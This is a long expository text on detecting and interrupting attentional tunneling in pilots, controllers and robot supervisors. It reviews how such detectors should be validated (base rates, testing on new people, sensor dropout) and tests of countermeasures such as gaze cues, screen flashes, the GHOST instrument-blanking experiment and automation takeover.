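Suppose a detector classifies a window of recent data once a second. It never misses tunneling, but it raises a false alarm in 4 percent of normal windows. Its usefulness depends on how common tunneling is:

| Per hour of use | Tunneling in 1% of windows | Tunneling in 10% of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds flagged correctly | 36 | 360 |
| Seconds flagged wrongly | 143 | 130 |
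| Share of flagged seconds that are right | 20% | 74% |

In the 1 percent case the detector's accuracy is 96 percent, but a device that never raised an alarm would be right 99 percent of the time. Accuracy alone therefore says little about a detector of rare events. A more useful figure is

share of alarms that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of windows that contain tunneling, s is the share of those windows that the detector flags, and f is the share of normal windows that it flags wrongly.

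Researchers design experiments to provoke failures of attention, so poor awareness is usually common in their data. In the augmented reality study by Qu and colleagues, awareness was poor in 40 percent of trials. Based on the precision and recall they reported, their model wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the windows with good awareness. If awareness were poor in only 1 percent of windows, a model with the same error rates would be right in about 5 percent of its warnings, compared with 79 percent in the study.

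The true rate of tunneling in routine work is hard to know, so an assessor should repeat the calculation for several values of p. A detector fails this check if its alarms are mostly right only when tunneling is implausibly common. In service, operators would stop responding to its alarms. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues, 2015) describes this "cry-wolf effect" as one of the usual explanations for pilots' failure to react to auditory alarms.

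Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several positive windows in a row. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because successive windows share most of their data, so errors tend to occur in runs. With independent errors, three false positives in a row would occur only about once every four hours. If a false alarm instead has an 80 percent chance of continuing into the next second, the 143 wrongly flagged seconds form about 29 separate false alarms an hour. Requiring three positive windows in a row removes only about 10 of them and delays detection by two seconds.

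Cutting the false alarms to about one an hour would require 16 positive windows in a row, which delays the alarm by 15 seconds. That could be acceptable for a slow descent like Eastern 401's, but not for a pilot who has ten seconds of "terrain" alerts left. A detector that sometimes misses tunneling can take even longer, because one negative window during an episode restarts the count.

### Testing on people the detector has never met

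Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the example of 600 windows of brain recordings from 30 people in *Model validation in machine learning*. They write that this is a sample of 30 for a claim about how a detector will do with new people. If researchers split the windows into training and test sets at random instead of by person, a classifier can do well on the test by recognizing people it has already seen.

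Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, compared two ways of dividing data into training and test sets for classifiers that identify people's physical activities from sensors. Putting windows from the same person in both sets raised measured performance by about 10 percent, and by 16 percent when the windows overlapped. Detectors of tunneling often use overlapping windows too.

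Eye movements can vary just as much from person to person. In *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (2021), classifiers used eye tracking to identify which reading task a person was doing. Their median accuracy with new people was between 52 and 57 percent, which is not far above guessing and much lower than their accuracy with people whose data they had been trained on.

Holding out all the data from some people avoids this, provided that no information from those data reaches the classifier another way. Baygin and colleagues warn against using the full data set to choose inputs or rescale measurements before dividing it. They also count any data used to decide when to stop training as part of development, which includes the data from the five people in the 2014 detector's checking set.

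A test on five new people is honest but imprecise. Suppose a detector's accuracy averages 85 percent and varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The margin of error on the average, at the usual 95 percent level, depends on how many people the researchers held out:

| People held out | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±12 points |
| 10 | ±7 points |
| 20 | ±5 points |
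| 30 | ±4 points |

An analyst who treated 100 windows from each of five people as 500 independent results would report a margin of only ±3 points. The analyst would put the detector's average accuracy with new people at 82 percent or higher, when it could be as low as 73. *Too Good To Be True* (2023) recommends testing on each person in turn, but notes that this can also give unrealistic results when there are few people.

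The clearest sign that a detector is unreliable is a large drop in accuracy when researchers split the same data by person, so that the detector is tested on people it was not trained on. An assessor should also ask for each person's result, because an average of 85 percent could come from four people at 95 percent and one at 45 percent.

Some detectors are meant to be trained separately for each user. *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Massé, Bartheye and Fabre, 2022) describes classifiers that use brain recordings to tell missed alarms from detected ones in a flight simulator. The best accuracy was 76.4 percent for a classifier trained on all participants. Individually trained classifiers reached 90.5 percent for the best participant, so a typical user should expect less than that. A fair test would train the detector on a person's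 early sessions and test it on later ones, to match how people would use it.

### Comparing attention within the same task

A detector can pass both of these checks and still be detecting what people are doing rather than whether they are tunneling. The 2014 detector may have learned to recognize steering, and the formulas that Lyu and colleagues found may show only that the autopilot was on. To rule this out, researchers have to compare people who are tunneling with people attending normally while both groups do the same job with the automation in the same mode.

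This is difficult even within a single flight. Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, recorded brain activity while 13 pilots flew a small airplane and pressed a button whenever they heard an alarm. Missed and detected alarms came from the same people in the same airplane, but the airplane was descending slightly on average when pilots missed alarms and climbing slightly when they detected them. It was also banked more steeply, and the pilots moved their heads differently.

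A classifier trained on these recordings could therefore learn to recognize maneuvering. Callan and colleagues found no significant relationship between head movement and the brain measure they were studying, but with 13 pilots they could have missed a weak one.

Giraudet and colleagues reduced this problem through the design of their experiment. Students in a laboratory watched short videos of an approach and decided whether the aircraft could land. Easy and hard decisions came in random order within one session, so the students could not settle into a different strategy for the hard ones. But the decisions still differed in difficulty, so the comparison is more about mental load than tunneling.

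Someone who has only the finished detector can compare it with a simple model that uses no sensors on the person, only information such as the phase of flight, the autopilot mode and the positions of the controls. If the simple model does as well as the detector, the gaze and heart data are adding nothing. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) shows why this kind of comparison is useful. In 72 participants, facial movements indicated workload well within a person. With new people, though, one set of facial measures reached 43 percent accuracy, while measures of task performance reached 51 percent. Combining the two gave 53 percent at best.

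### New interfaces, new people and experts

Few studies have tested whether a tunneling detector developed on one system works on another. The closest evidence comes from related classifiers, most of which estimate mental load.

*REVELIO* (2025) collected 96 sessions from 83 people using four applications. Models trained on a single application failed to generalize. Models trained on several did better, with a probability above 0.79 of rating a random high-load case above a random low-load one (chance is 0.5). But that result holds for applications represented in the training data, so it does not show that the models would work on a new one.

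Transfer seems easier when the mental task stays the same and only the surroundings change. *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking* (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell when people searching a scene were looking at their target. When tested on new users in workshop scenes, classifiers trained on workshop scenes reached a best accuracy of 81.9 percent. Those trained on pictures of desktops were less accurate in the workshop scenes, but still far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

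Explicit rules also lose accuracy when applied to a different task. *GazeMind* (2026) uses a language model to estimate mental load from gaze, following written rules for each task. On a game, rules written for that game had an accuracy of 60.6 percent, and rules written for reading were 5.5 points less accurate. When the game's rules were applied to reading, accuracy was 53.2 percent. But an analyst with labeled samples could produce rules for a new task without retraining the model.

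A detector trained on novices may flag experts as abnormal, or the reverse. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 80 studies. In one, experienced pilots looked at several instruments without staying long on any. At sea, expert operators looked outside more than novices. Pilots' gaze also varied with their background, with commercial pilots looking more at the instrument panel and military pilots more through the window. A detector that counts long looks outside the cockpit would probably raise more alarms about military pilots, whether or not they were neglecting anything.

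A change of role can have a similar effect. Babu, JeevithaShree and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Pilots' Cognitive Load From Ocular Parameters Through Simulation and In-Flight Studies*, put eye-tracking glasses on the crew of a two-seat military jet. During takeoff, maneuvers and landing, the pilot in command made more than twice as many fixations per second as the observer. The study compared one pilot with one less experienced observer on separate flights, so the difference could come from the individuals rather than their roles. Still, supervising an autopilot is more like the observer's job, and thresholds set on people flying by hand may not suit supervisors.

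Babu and colleagues also recorded practice attacks in which the pilot dived toward a target on the ground. The pilot's gaze stayed in a small region near the middle of the head-up display, as the maneuver required. A detector developed without data from this task could classify every dive as tunneling. Poor transfer usually shows up as alarms clustered around one maneuver, display or group of users, which an overall accuracy figure can hide.

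### When gaze and awareness disagree

A gaze-based detector can correctly identify where someone looked and still be wrong about what they noticed. In the Hong Kong experiment by Li and colleagues, a detector that counted every look as awareness would have misjudged 38 percent of the warnings that students failed to record correctly. Such a detector can also miss things people did notice, since participants in Li's thesis sometimes responded correctly to an aircraft label they had seen only in peripheral vision.

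Sounds separate gaze from awareness more completely, because people can hear an alarm without looking at it. In an experiment by Callan and colleagues, 13 pilots heard about 900 short chirps during a flight of roughly an hour. One chirp in five was the alarm, which swept in the opposite direction from the others. An instructor made the flying hard by diverting the pilots to a grass airstrip that was difficult to see, simulating engine failures and having them fly low circuits.

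The pilots detected 62 percent of the alarms on average, with individual rates from 35 to 84 percent. They pressed the button for only about 1 percent of the other chirps, so they could tell the sounds apart. Responses slower than two seconds counted as misses, but each pilot made only three or four such responses.

The 38 percent miss rate may not apply to real warnings, because the chirps had no bearing on the flight and a pilot gliding toward a field might reasonably give them little attention. Callan and colleagues also excluded five other people, some of them because they had missed too few alarms to analyze, which would inflate the average miss rate.

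Under high load, the students tested by Giraudet and colleagues missed more than 31 percent of the alarm tones. With no other task, each of the 15 students in the analysis had detected at least 95 percent. But under load they had two seconds to answer the landing question and then report the tone, so some of the misses may be tones they heard but ran out of time to report.

The cause of this deafness is less settled than the fact that it happens. According to *The unnoticed zoo*, 21 of 28 people in an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie noticed an unexpected tone when their visual task was easy, while only seven did when it was hard. Murphy and colleagues later found no effect of load in four experiments, but these were all auditory, so the results may not conflict. A detector that infers missed alarms from high load alone would rely on a relationship that doesn't always hold.

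An operator's general ability is also no substitute for a measurement taken at the time. Kreitz (2015), in *Does working memory capacity predict cross modally induced failures of awareness*, found that neither working memory nor skill at the main task predicted who would notice an unexpected event. People can also misjudge their own performance. The pilots' estimates of how many alarms they had detected were wrong by 13 percentage points on average, and by 41 in the worst case.

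Researchers can test how reliable a gaze-based detector is by inserting probes that people could notice by looking directly, through peripheral vision or by ear, then comparing the detector's output with what people report. The detector is failing if people miss probes while its output is normal, or respond promptly to probes while it classifies them as tunneling.

### When the sensors lose the signal

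Callan and colleagues fitted each pilot with 64 electrodes, but an average of only 26 gave usable signals in flight. The locations of the working electrodes varied between pilots, so a detector that relied on one particular location would often have had no signal. One flight's recording also ended early when a battery failed.

Eye trackers have different problems in an aircraft. Babu and colleagues found that changes in pupil size tracked workload in a simulator with 14 participants, but found no significant differences across four real flights, which they attribute to changing sunlight. Their glasses worked in turns at five times the force of gravity, but the equipment could not tell a blink from a moment when vibration made it lose track of the eye. A tracker mounted on a screen would lose a pilot who looked sideways. A tracker in the helmet would avoid that, but would need stricter approval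 because it would become part of the ejection system.

Missing eye-tracking data can lead a detector to the wrong answer. Suppose an operator glances from the main screen to a side panel and back, and the tracker loses the eye during the glance. Software that ignores the gap records no transitions instead of two, so a switching rate calculated over 10.5 seconds is 11.4 per minute too low, and the operator appears to be tunneling when they were checking something else. Software that treats every gap as normal attention misses real tunneling when the tracker loses the eyes of someone leaning over a jammed light fitting. It is safer for the detector to have a third output, "no reading", for these gaps.

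Calibration can drift too. If the glasses slip and shift every gaze position by two degrees, looks at the altimeter may be recorded as looks at the instrument beside it, with no gap in the data to reveal the error. The system can check for drift by occasionally asking the operator to look at a known point, preferably during quiet periods, and by comparing gaze with actions that nearly always require a look, such as typing on a small keypad.

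Researchers commonly exclude people with poor recordings from their analysis, as Lyu and colleagues did with five of 26, but an installed detector has to work for all its users. An assessor should ask what share of people and of working time produced no usable reading, and whether the gaps coincided with head turns, bright light or emergencies.

### Readable rules and opaque models

An assessor may have to choose between a rule anyone can read and a more accurate model that is hard to explain. Accuracy matters a great deal when tunneling is rare. If tunneling occurs in 1 percent of windows, a model that cuts the false alarm rate from 4 to 2 percent raises the share of correct alarms from 20 to 34 percent. Complex models can also combine weak signals that would be useless as separate rules. Qu and colleagues' network was about seven percentage points more accurate than logistic regression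 on people who were not in the training data.

A readable rule lets people find some mistakes without an experiment. Anyone who knows how an autopilot works can see why the rule "never looks at the attitude indicator" might detect automated flight rather than attentional tunneling. A similar flaw in a neural network could go unnoticed until the network failed in use. Massé and colleagues argue for explainable methods of detecting missed alarms, partly so that people can understand the resulting systems. A rule can also show the operator what to look at.

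A readable rule can still be wrong, as the attitude indicator rule shows. When an analyst can define the danger as neglect of a known display for a known time, an explicit rule is probably better than an opaque model, because its errors are easier to predict and it needs less data. An opaque model should have to outperform that rule on new people doing the same task, by enough to matter at a realistic rate of tunneling. Explanations of the model's individual alarms would not replace this test.

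### A validation protocol

The following plan would address all of these problems for a detector used first in a simulator and then in a real vehicle. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. Before collecting test data, the researchers write down what counts as tunneling, how long a response may take, and what output triggers an alarm. They do not change these afterward.
2. They recruit 30 people who played no part in development. The group includes experts, newcomers and people from each professional background that will use the system.
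3. Everyone does the same task with the automation in the same mode. Sessions are long and mostly uneventful, so that tunneling is about as common as it would be in real work.
4. The software inserts a probe once when the detector's output is high and once when it is low, in random order. If the detector works, people should miss more of the probes at high output. If they miss 18 of 30 at high output and 6 of 30 at low output, for example, it is measuring something relevant to awareness.
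5. Half of the participants get visual probes and half get sounds. After the last probe, the researchers ask what participants noticed and whether they chose not to respond.
6. The researchers compare the detector with a simple neglect rule and with a classifier that knows only the state of the machine.
7. They count false alarms per hour during ordinary work. If 30 hours pass without one, the true rate could still be about one every ten hours.
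8. They repeat the test on a second interface and in the real vehicle without adjusting the detector. They report results for every person, including those whose sensors failed, and the share of time with no reading.

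## Interrupting the fixation once it is detected

A person who is tunneling may miss an alarm meant to redirect their attention. In the robot experiment, most people in the control group said they had noticed none of the three changes on the screen that signaled a low battery, and they might have missed a fourth change too. Dehais and colleagues explain this with Posner and Dehaene's theory of attention, in which people move their attention by releasing it from one thing, shifting it, and engaging it on another. An alarm gives the person something new to attend to, but this does little good if they can't release their attention from what they are already doing.

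A cognitive countermeasure frees the person's attention by briefly removing the information they are concentrating on from the display and showing a message about the neglected problem in the same place. Milder options include a cue near the point of gaze or a change in the look of the display. The most intrusive option is to hand control to automation. Stronger interventions are harder to miss, but they do more harm when the person was right to concentrate.

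### Cues near the point of gaze

A small cue does little harm if the detector raises a false alarm, because the person can ignore it. But they can also ignore or miss the cue when they are fixated.

In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) compared five alerts in a simplified radar simulation. The 30 participants, most of them engineers and five of them controllers, worked for the French civil aviation research center. Each participant guided one aircraft along a route and had to click on any other aircraft that showed an alert. The alerts appeared at least 19 centimeters from the guided aircraft, where people see color less well.

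| Alert | What changed on the screen | Missed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Colored text | An orange-red word appeared on the aircraft's label | 20 |
| Blinking text | The word blinked | 21 |
| Moving box | Four yellow chevrons pulsed around the label | 0 |
| Converging circles | Circles started at the guided aircraft and closed in on the other one | 0 |
| Darkened screen | Everything else faded, and the aircraft with the alert shook | 0 |

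Controllers already used both kinds of text alert in their work, and the blinking one signaled a possible collision. Participants took about three seconds longer to respond to text than to the other designs. They responded fastest to the circles and the darkened screen, but made more mistakes guiding their own aircraft with these designs. They complained that the darkened screen was extremely intrusive, interrupted work that might matter more than the alert, and made that work hard to resume. The moving box caused no such drop in performance, so Imbert and colleagues preferred it for ordinary use and suggested keeping the more intrusive designs for extreme emergencies.

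Participants missed no alerts with three of the designs, but they knew that alerts would come, were told to answer them first, and had about 20 seconds to do so. The result therefore does not show that these designs would free someone who was tunneling.

The circles started at the guided aircraft because participants were probably looking there. With an eye tracker, a system can respond to where a person is actually looking and leave out cues for things they have already seen. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested such a system with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy, while three simulated operators used unmanned aircraft to search for missile sites along its route. The commander could stop the convoy, reroute it or reassign the aircraft, and had to monitor three 70-inch screens and a touchscreen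 table.

The eye tracker detected when the commander looked at the main map screen. If the commander did not notice an important change, such as the loss of an aircraft, within three seconds, the system displayed a message, changed the color of a status indicator or made a red box blink. Many of these cues appeared next to the mission timeline, which commanders looked at often. The system gave no cue if the commander was already looking at the relevant area.

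Every student completed one mission with the cues and one without. Their score depended on how much of the convoy's health remained, how long the mission took, and how many late air strikes they reported. Scores were higher with the cues (p = .013), but only among students whose first mission had no cues. Students who had the cues first scored about the same on both missions (p = .77).

Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help mainly people who already know the task, but practice could produce the same pattern even if the cues help everyone equally. Students who had the cues on their second mission had both cues and practice on that mission. Students who had the cues first did the second mission with practice but no cues, and their improvement from practice could have hidden the benefit of the cues. If so, the cues did help, by roughly as much as one mission's practice.

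The gaze results are less convincing. With the cues, the median time students spent looking at the convoy's health bar fell from 19 to 13 seconds, and their fixations on it were shorter. Jei and colleagues think that students checked the bar more without the cues because the convoy was taking more damage. If so, better performance caused the change in gaze. They found no reliable differences for the timeline, the messages or the communication indicators. They made 16 comparisons, so about one would probably have reached significance by chance. The cues also made no reliable difference to how quickly students decided after an interruption.

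No student complained that the cues were annoying or uncomfortable, but 88 percent said they had not noticed them, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of how people would react to cues they did notice. One student who remembered the messages said they had prompted a quicker reassignment of the aircraft. Jei and colleagues suggest that the others may have used the information without being aware of it. They may also have read the messages and taken them for a normal part of the display.

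The experiment did not include cues that appeared regardless of gaze, so it cannot show whether using the eye tracker improved on a well-placed message alone.

### Changing the whole display

A change that covers the whole screen is visible wherever on the screen a person is looking. *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) tested a transparent orange-red flash that covered a simulated radar screen for 0.3 seconds when the simulator warned that two aircraft were too close together. Twenty-two experienced air traffic controllers each worked through two 15-minute scenarios with six warnings in each. The flash accompanied the warnings in only one scenario, and the controllers were not told about it in advance.

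Controllers detected 69 percent of the warnings with the flash and 58 percent without it. Their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds, and they guided their aircraft about equally well in both scenarios.

Only half of the controllers understood what the flash was for. The others thought the software or screen had failed, or that the researchers were trying to stress them. With the flash, the controllers who understood it detected 92 percent of the warnings, compared with 47 percent for the others. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers would need training. That seems sensible, but the two percentages may exaggerate how much training would help. A controller who spots a warning just after a flash can easily work out the connection, so detecting warnings may have helped controllers understand the flash.

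### Removing information in the GHOST experiment

Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron (2003), in *GHOST*, tested a more drastic change, removing an instrument. They had seen the need for it in an earlier simulator experiment in which ten pilots had to manage their fuel. One pilot was convinced that he could refuel at a certain waypoint, although the cockpit map showed otherwise. When his fuel did not increase, he assumed he had missed the waypoint and went back to it, repeating this until he ran out of fuel.

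GHOST was a flight simulator with a program that tracked what the pilot was doing. The program recorded the flight parameters every second and turned them into statements such as "landing gear down" or "altitude within limits". The researchers interviewed each pilot to set these limits. For example, a pilot who had to fly at 2,500 feet would say how far he could stray from that altitude and still feel safe.

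The program compared these statements with a reference model of the flight. The model listed the goals of the mission, the conditions that the pilot should meet for each goal, and the few conditions that were crucial. The researchers illustrate this with a landing at Francazal, an airfield near Toulouse:

| | Reference | Observed | Crucial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | 116 | 116 | No |
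| Route | Correct | Correct | No |
| Landing gear | Down | Down | No |
| Flaps | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | No |
| Visibility | Good | Poor | Yes |

The flaps and the visibility both differ from the reference, but the program reports a conflict only over the visibility, because a pilot can still land with the flaps at setting 3, even though setting 2 is better. Ignoring such differences keeps the system from reacting to every small departure from the plan. But a conflict is not evidence of tunneling, since a pilot who has seen the fog and decided to risk the landing produces the same conflict.

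In December 2002, pilots with five to 3,500 hours of experience flew the simulator. Nineteen of the 21 took off from Toulouse-Blagnac airport and tried to land at Francazal, where fog made a safe landing impossible. The right decision was to return to Blagnac.

The researchers expected pilots to concentrate on the horizontal situation indicator, an instrument that shows the route and any deviation from it. They therefore used this instrument for the countermeasure, which consisted of three steps:

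1. The indicator disappeared for a few seconds.
2. Two short messages took its place. One warned that landing was dangerous, and the other told the pilot to look at the central display.
3. The central display explained that visibility at Francazal was low and told the pilot to fly back to Blagnac.

A person at another computer triggered these steps based on the conflicts the program had found, and could also make a display blink or fade.

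| Outcome | No countermeasure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to Blagnac | 0 | 9 |
| Landed at Francazal through a gap in the fog | 3 | 1 |
| Crashed | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 12 |

If the countermeasure had no effect, a difference this large in the number of pilots who returned would occur by chance about 0.3 percent of the time. The pilots who turned back said that the countermeasure had changed their minds and that briefly losing the instrument had not stressed them. Of the three who did not turn back, two said they had knowingly flown badly to test the simulator. The third, who had circled Francazal five times before the countermeasure came, said he was obsessed with landing and had not noticed the countermeasure.

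The other two pilots flew a scenario in which the left engine failed. One received no help, did not notice the failure, and hit the ground. The other received a message about the failure and the direction of a landing ground, and landed there immediately.

A milder intervention was enough for simple mistakes. When nine pilots made mistakes such as selecting the wrong radio frequency or forgetting to raise the landing gear, the display they were watching blinked and showed what the error was. All nine corrected it immediately.

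The wording of a message also mattered. Pilots ignored "Don't land" because they took it for a bug in the simulator, but they responded to "Fly back to Blagnac". Because the countermeasure both removed the instrument and told pilots what to do, it is hard to know how much the removal contributed. A clear instruction alone, perhaps from a copilot, might have worked just as well. The later robot experiment, in which everyone who received the countermeasure noticed the low battery, has the same weakness.

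The two groups also differed before the countermeasure was used. Five of the seven pilots without it crashed or landed after a single circuit of the airfield, whereas all 12 pilots in the other group flew at least two circuits before it came. Those 12 may have been more cautious from the start, which would have made them more likely to turn back even without the countermeasure. Dehais and colleagues do not explain how they assigned pilots to the groups.

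### Handing control to automation

Messages and blank displays leave the decision to the person, so they cannot stop someone who has seen the problem and chosen to carry on. Automation can, if it has the authority to take over, but the takeover can confuse people. In the robot experiment, the robot took control when its battery ran low, and participants who did not understand why kept taking control back.

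Yoo, Lee and Landry (2015), in *Detection of Operator Performance Breakdown as an Automation Triggering Mechanism*, proposed a trigger for such a takeover in work at NASA's Ames Research Center. They define a performance breakdown as a period in which

P < P(crit) for longer than ε

where P is the operator's performance on the primary task, P(crit) is the lowest acceptable level, and ε is the time the operator has to recover.

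In a test of the definition, 15 people used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for 18 minutes. The primary task was to use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window, and it became harder every two minutes. Participants also had to respond to warning lights and manage fuel levels. They were asked to say when they felt their performance had broken down, and 12 did.

Yoo and colleagues then tried 25 combinations of error limit and duration to see which came closest to the moment each person had reported. These are the average results for three of them:

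| Distance from center | For longer than | Breakdown time detected | Normal time flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 10 s | 73% | 27% | 15 s |
| 20 pixels | 15 s | 51% | 10% | 172 s |
| 25 pixels | 25 s | 41% | 2% | 141 s |

Stricter limits reduced false detections but also led to more missed breakdowns and usually much slower detection. The best limits varied by operator, from 10 to 25 pixels and from 5 to 25 seconds, so a system would probably have to learn each operator's normal performance first. No automation took over during the experiment, so the results do not show whether a takeover would have helped.

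A trigger based on the operator's performance needs no eye tracker and no estimate of what the operator is attending to. It responds to poor performance, whether the cause is overload, fatigue or lack of skill. But someone who is tunneling on the primary task may do that task very well, so a trigger that measures only that task would not fire. To detect tunneling, it would have to measure performance on the tasks that the operator might neglect.

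Even then, a performance measure would usually respond later than a gaze measure. On Eastern 401, an eye tracker might have shown that nobody was checking the altimeter while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet. A performance measure could have responded only once the aircraft had left that altitude, but it would have been less likely to raise a false alarm, because by then something was wrong.

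### Deciding when to intervene

An intervention can remove information just when the person needs it. The robot stood still during its seven-second countermeasure, but an aircraft cannot stop, and on an approach at 140 knots it travels more than 200 meters in three seconds. Dehais and colleagues point out that removing information from a head-up display is less risky, because the pilot can find it on other instruments.

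A simple calculation shows how reliable a detector needs to be. Let q be the probability that the person is tunneling when the system is about to intervene, B the expected benefit of intervening if they are, and C the expected harm if they are not. Intervening is worthwhile if

qB > (1 − q)C

If only 20 percent of a detector's alarms are correct, as in one of the examples in the previous section, the benefit has to be more than four times the harm. A small cue will often meet that condition, but blanking a flight instrument near the ground may not.

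Dehais and colleagues argue that countermeasures should be used only when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk, as with an imminent collision or a loss of control. Trying an ordinary alert first also helps the system tell who is tunneling. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people flagged by a detector are tunneling, and that 30 percent of those 20 respond to an alert, compared with 90 percent of the other 80. The people who don't respond will then include 14 who are tunneling and eight who are not. If the system intervenes only with these 22 people, 64 percent of its interventions will be with someone who is tunneling, compared with 20 percent if it intervenes with everyone flagged.

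Waiting for a response takes time, however, so it would make sense to base the wait on how long the person still has to recover. A system could wait half a minute during a slow descent, but not when an aircraft is diving toward the ground. Waiting may also make the fixation harder to break. The GHOST researchers suggest this based on the pilot who circled five times, but one pilot is very little evidence.

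People may also get used to an intervention. Saint-Lot and colleagues warn that controllers could stop responding to the red flash if it came often, and suggest varying its appearance slightly each time. Imbert and colleagues recommend making the most noticeable alerts rare. The experiments were too short to test whether controllers would get used to the flash, since each controller saw it in only one 15-minute scenario. But people may mistake a rare intervention for a fault, as some of the controllers did. Practicing with it in a simulator should help.

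None of these experiments used a tunneling classifier to trigger a countermeasure in real time. In GHOST, a person triggered the countermeasures. In the robot experiment, an experimenter triggered the countermeasure together with the battery failure. The red flash accompanied every warning in its scenario. In 2020, Saint-Lot and colleagues still described triggering countermeasures from eye tracking and other sensors as future work.

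The 2026 system for mission commanders comes closest, because it used gaze to trigger cues automatically. But it only checked whether the commander had noticed a particular change within three seconds, and did not estimate whether they were tunneling. That may be the better trigger for many purposes, because it identifies what the person has missed and so what the system should show them. A classifier that uses only heart rate, the number of areas looked at and the switching rate cannot identify what was missed.

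## Supervising autonomous vehicles and software agents

A person who oversees eight robots one at a time always leaves seven unattended, so neglecting a robot is a sign of tunneling only if that robot needs attention more than the one being watched. An engineer who runs several software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks such as writing and testing code) has a similar problem. Someone supervising a self-driving car has only one machine to monitor but may look at the wrong part of the road.

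### Dividing attention among robots

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, tried to calculate where an operator's attention should go. In their simulated mission, operators had eight minutes to send robots into an unmapped building and collect 22 objects. Operators scored a point for each object and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end. They had to give the robots destinations, and the robots found their own routes, which operators could correct. To help a robot pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining camera images.

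In the first study, 16 people each managed teams of two, four, six and eight robots. They scored best with four to six. With eight, they could have done as well as with six by leaving two idle, but only three people did. The others tended to send too many robots in, then spent the last minute trying to get them out. This looks more like poor planning than tunneling, since an operator with too many robots will neglect some without fixating on any.

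Crandall and colleagues used data from this study to build a model with four parts:

- how a robot's situation changes while the operator is working with it
- how it changes while the operator neglects it
- how long the operator takes to choose the next robot
- which robot the operator chooses

A simulation combined these parts to predict a score. The researchers then kept the first three parts fixed and searched for a better strategy for choosing robots. For each minute of the mission, a strategy ranked four kinds of robot that might need help. Four kinds can be ranked in 24 ways, so there are about 110 billion possible strategies over eight minutes. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies the rest. The model predicted that the best strategy found for eight robots would raise the average score by nearly three points.

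This comes close to calculating the optimum in Wickens's definition of tunneling, because the second part of the model describes what neglect costs. In a second study, 12 people managed eight robots in each of three modes:

| Mode | Who chose the next robot | Choices that matched the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator | About 50% |
| Guided | The operator, with the model's suggestions highlighted | About 60% |
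| Automatic | The computer, though the operator could reject its choice | Over 95% |

Random choices would have matched about 30 percent of the time.

Following the model did not improve scores. They were lowest in the automatic mode, although the differences between modes were not statistically significant (p = .61). The test's degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers analyzed the 36 missions as if a different person had done each one. This would have made a real difference harder to detect, so the result does not show that the modes are equally good.

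The model failed partly because people spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode. They had not chosen the robot, so they sometimes needed time to work out what it was doing. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer times into the model, its predictions matched the results. They had already needed to correct the model once, because a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive and cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15.

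A detector that treated every departure from this model as a sign of tunneling would have raised many false alarms. In the manual mode, about half of people's choices differed from the model's, with no measurable loss in score.

Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model should guide an operator's attention rather than dictate it. The scores do not show that guidance works better, but eight of the 12 participants liked the guided mode best. Eight liked the automatic mode least, even though it reduced reported workload. Several said the highlighting had alerted them to robots they might otherwise have missed, which was also the purpose of the gaze-based cues for mission commanders.

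### Asking operators why they looked

Eye tracking can show that an operator turned from one robot to another, but not why. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool that replays people's own gaze to them and prompts them to explain it. Twelve people who had never used a gaze annotation system tested the tool. Each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots doing household tasks or searching a hallway for a missing person. For each robot, the screen showed views from the ceiling, the robot's head and its gripper.

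Attune selected some of the gaze shifts from the last five minutes, mostly those in which the participant had looked at both views for at least a tenth of a second. For each shift, participants explained why they had looked away from one view and why they had looked at the other. They also recorded whether the shift was deliberate or a reaction to something, and how clearly they remembered it. A language model grouped the explanations into patterns, which participants could correct.

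Zhou and colleagues also calculated how strongly each kind of robot activity attracted attention:

attraction score = share of gaze shifts toward the activity / share of time it occupied

If gripping took up 10 percent of the time but attracted 20 percent of the shifts, its score would be 2. Precise movements of the gripper and arm scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. The low score for standing idle could matter in real supervision, because a robot standing still may be stuck and need help. One participant felt bored when a robot got stuck and became interested again when it seemed to find a new object. But participants were watching recordings and could not have helped the robot, so they had little reason to keep checking it.

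People who watched the same kind of scene agreed fairly well about which actions attracted their attention. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was between 0.54 and 0.70, compared with 0.24 for all 12 participants together. A gaze threshold set for a kitchen scene might therefore not suit a hallway search. The differences between individuals are harder to interpret, because each person saw a different combination of videos. Participants also had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked.

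Explanations like these could help distinguish someone who deliberately watched one robot for a long time from someone who forgot about the other. However, people may invent a reason that fits what they see in the replay. One participant could not tell whether the tool helps with remembering or "makes me fake remember".

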